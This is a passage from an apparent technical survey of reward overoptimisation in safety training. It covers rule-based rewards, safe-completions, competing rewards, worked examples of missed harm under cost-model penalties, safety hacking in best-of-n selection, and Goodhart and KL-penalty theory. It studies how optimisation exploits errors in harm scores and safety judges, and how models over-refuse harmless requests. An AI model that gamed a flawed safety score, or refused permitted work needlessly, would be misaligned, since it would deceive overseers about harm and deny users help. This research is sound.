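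The objective J has the same limitation. If the training prompts are all conversations, the penalty does not count harm during agentic work. A second harm score covering only the same conversations would not help. The Anthropic result is therefore evidence about the range of situations that safety training covers, not specifically about the number of scores.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards were an early attempt to reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu and colleagues first sort requests by whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. A grader model then estimates the probability that simple statements about a reply are true, such as that it refuses, criticises the user or answers the question. The researchers add a weighted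 sum of these probabilities, the rule-based reward, to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

The reward weights are chosen so that good replies rank above bad ones for each type of request. A polite refusal ranks first if the request is dangerous and near the bottom if it is harmless. The final reward is still one number, but it now includes a direct penalty for refusing a harmless request.

The table shows how human evaluators rated three large models.

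| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% |

The rule-based reward nearly eliminated the extra refusals but allowed some unsafe replies. On real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, the rule-based model produced unsafe content in about 4% of replies by OpenAI's automated measure, compared with about 0.2% for the model trained on human safety data. Mu and colleagues summarise the balance with an F1 score, which weights the two columns in the table equally. The rule-based model scores 97.1, the model with no safety training 95.8, and the model trained on human safety data 91.7. The score is therefore a poor guide for a developer who cares more about unsafe content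 than about needless refusals.

These models differed in their data as well as their rewards, so the table does not show the effect of relying on the safety score alone. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates that effect. The researchers removed the helpfulness reward for safety-related prompts, leaving only the rule-based reward on those prompts, and kept the rest of the training the same. Over-refusal increased only slightly, perhaps because the rules already discouraged needless refusals. In another experiment, changing the ratio of dangerous to harmless prompts in training produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, so the choice of prompts matters as well as the reward.

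### Safe-completions

Before OpenAI changed its criteria for a safe reply, it trained models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this made the decision depend on wording. The reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

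Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. One model scores its safety s from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h·s

A refusal also counts as helpful if it gives a good explanation or suggests a safe alternative. When the reward is the product of helpfulness (h) and safety (s), a severe violation with s = 0 scores zero however helpful it is, whereas enough helpfulness could offset a subtracted penalty. A completely unhelpful refusal also scores zero. The product still permits trade-offs in less serious cases. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 scores 0.7, while a fully safe reply with h = 0.6 scores 0.6, so training would favour the minor violation.

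Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An automated grader found that safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, whose answers can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Safety was similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly on benign prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The increase on malicious prompts is partly due to the grading, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. The training reward treats refusals in much the same way.

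Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared the two models on prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

The remaining unsafe replies were also less harmful. OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe-completions, and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. An automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking is also newer and more capable than o3, so the change in safety training may explain only part of this difference.

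Even the matched pair does not isolate the effect of the reward, because safe-completion training also uses different example replies, which teach the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with suggestions. The results support the method as a whole, but the product formula might contribute only a little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

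### Competing rewards

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) study models that write out their reasoning before answering. They argue that if training gives a single reward for the whole text, two responses with similar final answers receive similar rewards even if only one contains careful reasoning about a possible danger. The reward therefore gives the model little guidance on how to reason about requests that have both harmful and innocent interpretations.

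Kim and Kumar first tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning usually avoided harmful ideas entirely, and when it did not, the final answer tended to be less safe. Kim and Kumar argue that a model should be able to explore a harmful interpretation and still give a safe answer, which would help it recognise when a suspicious-looking request is innocent.

The method uses two opposing rewards on harmful prompts. One increases with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a cap, and the other increases with the safety of the final answer. On harmless prompts, the method rewards the model for helpfulness.

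When the researchers added the two opposing rewards together, the model soon learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where its answers also became less helpful. They then stopped training on responses whose answers were already fully safe, and the reasoning became less harmful instead. The version that worked applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the safety reward only to the answer. They named the resulting model SEAR-1.5B.

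One study compared training methods by measuring how often a model resisted attacks designed to obtain harmful answers and how often it complied with harmless prompts from XSTest and two similar benchmarks. It combined the two rates using a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

| Reward during training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
| Reasoning and answer rewards added together | 0.910 |
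| Reasoning and answer rewards applied separately | 0.930 |

All three methods used the same starting model, data and reward models, so this comparison is much better controlled than those in the Safety VQA or safe-completion studies. Nearly half of the improvement came from adding the reasoning reward while training still used a single reward for the whole response. The rest came with the separate rewards, although that version also changed which responses training used. The experiment supports the view that assigning one reward to a whole response causes part of the problem, but SEAR still relies on one safety score for its final answer.

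The combined score also makes it hard to tell how much over-refusal fell. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71, and between two models with the same average, the score slightly favours the one with less even results on the two measures. Kim and Kumar produced each model by averaging the weights of four training runs, which reduces random variation, but they report no margin of error for the differences.

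In another test, the researchers inserted harmful reasoning at the start of the model's response and let it continue. On one set of harmful prompts, the final answers scored 0.901 for safety after training with SEAR, 0.894 after training that added the rewards together, and 0.869 after training that rewarded only the answer. The scores came from the same moderation system that supplied the safety reward in training, so they miss any harm that system fails to detect.

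## How errors in a learned score grow under optimisation

A cost model's low error rate before training can be misleading, because training can make the few harmful replies it misses more common. If harmful replies earn extra reward, the ones the cost model misses keep that reward without a penalty. They become the highest-scoring replies available, so the assistant learns to produce more of them.

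### A worked example of missed harm

Suppose that 90% of the original model's replies are safe and 10% are harmful. The cost model catches 99% of the harmful ones, so 9.9% of all replies are caught and 0.1% are harmful but missed. Harmful replies get 2 more points of reward than safe ones, because a detailed answer to a dangerous request usually scores as more helpful than a refusal. The penalty term subtracts 10 points from each caught reply and nothing from the rest.

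The ideal policy described earlier reweights each reply by exp((R − λC)/β). At β = 1, the factor is 1 for safe replies, about 0.0003 for caught ones and about 7.4 for missed ones. Lowering β weakens the KL term and so increases optimisation pressure.

| Weight on KL (β) | Harmful and caught | Harmful and missed | True harm | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 0 |
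| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | almost 0 | 77% | 77% | 4.8 |

Light optimisation makes the model much safer, because it removes nearly all the harm that the cost model can detect. True harm is lowest, at about 0.46%, near β = 1.7 and rises beyond that, while measured harm keeps falling towards zero. A developer who sees only the harm score would conclude that the last model in the table is the safest.

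Raising the penalty coefficient does not help. If λ is ten times higher, a caught reply loses 100 points instead of 10, but a missed reply still loses nothing, and true harm at β = 0.25 stays at 77%. A Lagrange multiplier would fall when it should rise, because measured harm is far below any reasonable limit.

Even a much better cost model gives only limited protection as β decreases. In the example, missed replies become as common as safe ones when β falls to about 0.29. If the cost model missed only a tenth as many replies, this would still happen at about 0.22, because the factor exp(2/β) grows so fast as β shrinks.

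For simplicity, the example gives all missed replies the same reward and lets training change their probability without affecting anything else. In a real network, an assistant that learns to refuse the requests that produced the caught replies may also learn to refuse the requests that produced the missed ones.

The same thing can happen without a penalty term. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three possible replies to a prompt. The original model gives two of them with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary output. Under the same exponential formula, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at β = 0.03, as probability moves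 from the worse common reply to the better one. At β = 0.005 it falls to 0.55, because the rare reply now has most of the probability.

### Searching for the errors

Best-of-n selects for missed harm even more directly. In the first example, it selects a harmful reply that the penalty missed whenever the n candidates include one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

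Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a closely related procedure, in which a learned safety filter discards some candidates and a reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when the selected reply has passed the filter but is unsafe. If 1% of the original model's replies are unsafe yet pass the filter and outscore every safe reply, the chance of safety hacking is at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

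A larger search favours unsafe replies only if the best of those that pass the filter outscore the best safe replies. If the best safe replies score higher, a larger search can favour them instead. A developer can't tell which case applies from the filter's average accuracy. Wachi and colleagues construct examples in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are as small as one likes, yet a large enough search almost always returns an unsafe reply. In their experiments with language models, safety hacking became more common as the number of candidates grew, mainly because unsafe replies that passed the filter more often outscored every safe candidate.

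### The gold-score experiment

Paying people to rate replies throughout training is expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues took their gold score from a large reward model. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the gold model.
2. Use it to choose the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. These are the proxies.
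4. Optimise a language model against one proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and record both scores along the way.

The proxy's error can be measured because the gold model can score any reply the language model produces. One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that scored well on both. Results for a single question are erratic in this way, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

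### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the original model. They set the original model's average to zero and found that these formulas fit the results:

- Best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL term. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain.

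Each gold-score curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5 and the gain is 1.25. That distance is a KL of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to a search over about 1,400 candidates.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, which is a KL of about 7.4 nats, and the gain there is about 1.36. The gold score falls back to its starting value at e times the peak distance, which in this example is a KL of about 55 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the original model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this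 but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

The researchers attribute the gold score's fall after its peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple regressional noise would slow the score's rise but never reverse it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

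Retraining the proxy during optimisation should delay the peak. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh data for each stage, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of βd log k. In the example above, three stages would roughly double the gold gain at d = 2.7, from 1.36 to 2.85. This prediction extrapolates from the single-stage curve and assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it. It suggests one reason why the repeated data collection in Safe RLHF might have helped.

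### What the KL penalty did to the gold score

The researchers ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then varied its weight in a separate experiment. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the same gold scores. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training earlier would have.

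On this evidence, the penalty limits overoptimisation by limiting optimisation, not by steering the model towards replies on which the proxy is more accurate. A developer still needs a gold score to find the peak and choose the weight. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

A later experiment shows that the penalty can also be too strong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with a smaller model judging pairs of stories during training and a 32-billion-parameter model supplying the gold score. They tried five weights on the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The weakest, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, and the strongest, 0.1, gave a much lower one. These runs may have ended before overoptimisation set in, so the result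 doesn't show that weak regularisation is safe in longer training. There are also theoretical reasons why a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the divergence small.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferences. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the same exponential formula to give each reply an implicit reward, β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. Training adjusts the model until these implicit rewards agree with the annotators' choices.

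Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation still occurs without a separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven weights on the KL term. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with ones from the dataset, and its verdicts served as the gold score.

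The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose with KL and then fell. When the KL term was weak, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data support a rise followed by a fall but don't determine its exact shape.

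The paper's explanation is that preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible replies and leave the probabilities of all the others undetermined, so the failure need not involve a faulty reward model. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring reply A to reply B and the other preferring B to A. If the original model gives all replies equal probability, DPO's loss is minimised whenever A and B are equally likely. The trained model could therefore give each a probability of one half, or put almost all its probability on a third reply that no one has rated. In a small artificial environment with a single preference, the researchers saw all three methods shift substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

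A developer who trains on safety preferences with DPO would have no separate harm score to inspect, but the model could still drift towards replies that no annotator had judged.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The early curves show that a peak exists but do not say how it depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is of order

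√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original model that the developer allows.

Their argument treats the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits follow:

- **Limited movement.** A policy that stays within K nats of the original model can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K).
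- **Limited data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the data contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of replies is relevant to a given prompt, there are on average at most 2pM candidates to choose between. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 log m), so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

The smaller of the two limits applies. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the original model cannot bring any more real improvement, but it can still raise the proxy score. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM).

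This makes the useful budget grow very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats, and twice as many justify 0.7. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons would support about 12.6 nats if p were 1, and about 8 if p were 0.01. No one knows p for a real model, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch. Even if p were 1, any budget between about 6 and 13 nats would be consistent with the bounds for this dataset, because the guaranteed gain depends on log(p√M), which would be half of 12.6.

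The experiments follow the gold-score design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 varied chat prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then scored 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with increasing n, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain. They repeated the analysis with the exponential formula from the worked example in place of best-of-n.

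For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, because √(log M) goes only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over this range of M and is close to a straight line in log M. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, which reversed about a third of them, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better in every setting. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns to more data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

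The fits are even weaker support for the budget rule. They test how the peak gain depends on M, but no experiment compared K = log(pM) with other choices. The researchers applied the exponential formula to a fixed pool of replies instead of training a new model, and they leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work. The theory also describes the best any method could do with the data. It predicts a plateau once K is large enough, whereas a model trained on a flawed proxy can get worse, as the earlier curves show.

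### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

Story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing between two cost models can be wrong to pick the one that agrees more often with human labels on a test set. They saved copies of one judge at several points in its training and used each copy to train a separate writing model. The copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better writer, by the gold rating, than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%.

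The same happened when judges that wrote out their reasoning were compared with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses. Its rating also fell less afterwards, by 60 points on average compared with 130 for the model trained by the reasoning judge.

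The reversal could have arisen because the test set consisted of stories written by people, while during training the judges rated stories from a model that was changing in response to their verdicts. It could also have come from the choice of gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge and may have shared some preferences with the judges it favoured. When a different model compared the best stories from each side, it chose those from verdict-only training 42 times out of 80, too close to even to confirm the advantage. High ratings also hid a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only model opened with the same line.

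### From quality scores to harm scores

All these gold-score experiments optimise general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, summarises a post or writes a story. None has a penalty term, so a developer can't use their peaks to decide how far to optimise R − λC. Harm also differs from quality in a way that matters for the curves, because it may be concentrated in a few replies. An average quality score would hardly move if harmful replies rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

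Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two chat models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, using a commercial safety judge called Jev. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability that the reply helps cause harm. For other prompts, the model was rewarded for not refusing. Before training, they found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful (about 11%). During training, a separate safety classifier labelled every reply, but its labels were not used in the reward.

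Harm of the kind Jev misses shrank in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although the worked example predicts that it should grow. The fall was statistically significant in seven runs. But in most runs, missed harm fell more slowly than the harm Jev could detect, so it made up a growing share of what remained. The training also made the models safer on an outside test. In runs that added a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts, the success rate of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

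When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to pass or fail in the reward, missed harm increased significantly in both runs. When they replaced Jev with an open safety classifier, missed harm increased in one of two runs, but only when measured with a second reference model. The reference models used to count missed harm also make mistakes. A human audit of replies from late in training found that only 13.3% of those that Jev had passed and the main reference model had flagged were harmful.

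The reward probably explains the difference from the worked example, where harmful replies earn 2 extra points, which makes the missed ones more common. Lee and colleagues gave no reward for helpfulness on harmful prompts, so a missed harmful reply scored about the same as a safe refusal. Without the bonus, missed harm in the example stays at about 0.1% of replies at every β, while its share of the remaining harm rises from 1% to nearly 100%. This is close to what happened with Jev. The chat assistant's objective would be a harder test because it rewards helpfulness on every prompt.

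## When a penalty for moving away from the original model fails

The KL term in J is the usual guard against an exploitable score. It is itself a single-number proxy for the requirement that training stay where the score can be trusted. How well it works depends largely on how often the score makes very large errors.

### Score, goal and error

Write the measured score of an output as

M = G + ξ

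where G is the goal, meaning the output's true value, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. For the chat assistant, M is R − λC, and a harmful reply that the cost model misses has a large positive error.

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(ξ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

so that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones. If P(ξ > x) = x⁻³, an error above 100 has a probability of one in a million. With an exponential distribution of mean 1, the probability is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

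The KL penalty works well when the goal and the error are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a small KL divergence then allows only a small rise in the average of either. They also prove that if the goal has no upper bound, the optimal policy's average goal value grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. Some of the optimisation still goes into raising the error, but never all of it.

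### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimisation as keeping only the outputs with M above a threshold m, then raising m. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between M and G among the selected outputs approaches zero, so further selection is useless. Further selection does harm in the strong form, because the correlation becomes negative.

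Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of G and exponential with mean 0.1. Once m reaches 1, the average G of the selected outputs stays at 0.90 however high m goes, which is the weak form of Goodhart failure.

When the error has a power-law tail, with P(ξ > x) = (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1, the average goal peaks at about 0.92 when m is about 1.07, which keeps the top 8% of outputs. For m of 1.1 or more, the average is m/(2m − 1), which gives 0.67 at m = 2 and 0.56 at m = 5. As m grows, it approaches 0.5, the average without selection. The correlation turns negative because the worst of the selected outputs tend to have the highest scores. An output with a low goal needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors above a higher cutoff tend to exceed it by more.

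In this example, M and G have a correlation of 0.96 over all outputs, which most developers would consider excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. This threshold is about half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since it gives a threshold of 30% for the example above, where selection keeps helping until 8%.

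Whether the penalty fails depends on whether the proxy's error or the true goal has the heavier tail. If the goal does, a very high score usually reflects a very good output, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection favors higher scores. This can't happen with a harm score, because harm can't fall below zero and so the goal has no long tail of ever-better replies.

### When the error depends on the goal

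These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be much worse when it is not. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every value of G, but its tail is slightly heavier where G is lower. Selection then favours the outputs with the most erratic scores, and the average value of G falls without limit. A cost model that was least reliable on the most dangerous replies would have this kind of error.

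Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and redefine the terms by what happens to the goal itself:

- **Benign:** the correlation among selected outputs goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the average goal approaches its minimum.

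El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the power-law example above strong, but it is only weak under these definitions because the goal falls back to its average and not below it.

For a goal and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, 80% of the measured score is real if c = 0, and 71% is real if c = 1. They conclude that when the goal and the error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the outcome, provided the goal varies more than the error.

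That conclusion holds for jointly normal variables but not for light tails in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is zero when the goal is outside the range −1 to 1, and normal with variance 4 when it is inside. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average goal never exceeds a modest level. (The paper puts the limit at 0, though the calculation gives 1.)

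Dependence between the goal and the error can also reverse the usual effect of tail thickness. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an average of 1 and outputs with low goals tend to have large errors. The error's tail is a power law, P(ξ > x) = x^−(b−1), where b is now a constant and a larger b gives a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 if b = 3 and about 0.000001 if b = 4. With the lighter tail, such a large error is likely only when the goal is even lower.

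### A very high score at almost no KL

When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay within a small KL divergence of the original model and still get a high score that doesn't reflect its true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. They call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when such a policy achieves no more true utility than the original model.

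The construction leaves nearly all of the model's behaviour unchanged. For a threshold t, it raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down everything else slightly to compensate. The extra outputs score at least t and appear about c/t of the time, so they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

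The table applies this with c = 10 to scores whose chance of exceeding x is x⁻³, for x above 1.

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the average by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats from the original distribution. The proof also applies to language models because a reply's score depends only on its finished text, so a policy can make chosen replies more likely by any amount.

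If true utility is light-tailed, a KL this small can barely raise it, so almost all of the increase in score is error. Utility could also fall. If harm is heavy-tailed, the figures in the table can be read as amounts of harm, and a model with a KL of 0.00003 could cause far more harm on average than the original.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary fixed penalty, score and KL are more likely to grow together, possibly along with utility. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold KL near a target, which limits light-tailed utility but not the score. In their informal argument, a model can change the quality of its normal replies, how often it exploits the score and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the score, reducing the quality of normal replies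 lowers the score only slightly and leaves more of the allowed KL for extreme exploits. They expect utility to end up near its original level, but they don't prove it.

Limiting the score's range prevents this failure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of K can change their average by at most √(K/2), or 0.1 when K is 0.02. Certifiable Safe RLHF uses a cost model with such a range, but Safe RLHF does not. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Clipping a harm score would likewise give a fairly harmful reply and a catastrophic one the same score.

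### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

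The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, but this would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is reassuring about ordinary outputs, but we can learn little about the far tail from samples of this size. The first row of the table above depends on scores that the original model produces once in a billion outputs. The search could reach rarer sequences but covered only a tiny part of the possible text, a limitation noted in the paper. Neither model was a cost model.

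Light tails also do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility depend on each other in practice, so that outputs with large errors tend to be bad. In the earlier example of missed harm, every error occurs on a harmful reply, so true harm can rise even though the scores are bounded.

Maier and colleagues argue that no one can know the tail of the error distribution in advance, because the error is the difference between the score and a goal that no one can write down. They treat the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for limiting optimisation by either stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. They are right that measuring the score does not measure the error. Their claim about the default is weaker because it extrapolates from theorems about particular distributions.

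### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point without assuming anything about tails. The paper represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Every policy is then a point in a convex region with flat walls, and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest.

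In two dimensions, this is like a room in which the proxy reward rises to the north and the true reward rises to the north-east. Training starts in the middle and heads north. After 5 units, it has gained 5 points of proxy reward and 3.5 of true reward. It then hits the north wall, which runs 20° north of due west, so it can gain more proxy reward only by sliding west along the wall. Another 5 units add 1.7 points of proxy reward but lose 2.1 points of true reward, because the westward movement loses more true reward than the northward movement gains.

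If the true reward had pointed only 10° east of north, the slide would have raised it by 0.9. The true reward falls only when its angle from the proxy is larger than the wall's slant. As training runs into one wall after another, each new direction gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

This leads to a stopping rule. The developer chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the room, where that length is 1, sliding along the wall gains 0.34 proxy reward per unit of distance. A developer who thinks the angle could be as large as 45° stops at the wall, because 0.34 is less than sin 45° (0.71), while one who is sure it is at most 10° continues, because 0.34 is more than sin 10°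 (0.17).

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle θ could start to fall.

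If the developer sets θ too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. That would be hard for a language model, because the angle depends on every possible behaviour, including text that no expert has seen. The rule also needs distances between occupancy measures. In large environments developers can only approximate these distances, which takes some computation and gives noisy results.

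### Chi-squared divergence instead of KL

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a condition that is easier to check, requiring only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For a chat assistant, the base policy is the original model. They count a trained policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

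Their alternative to the KL penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures,

χ² = E[μ/μ₀ − 1]

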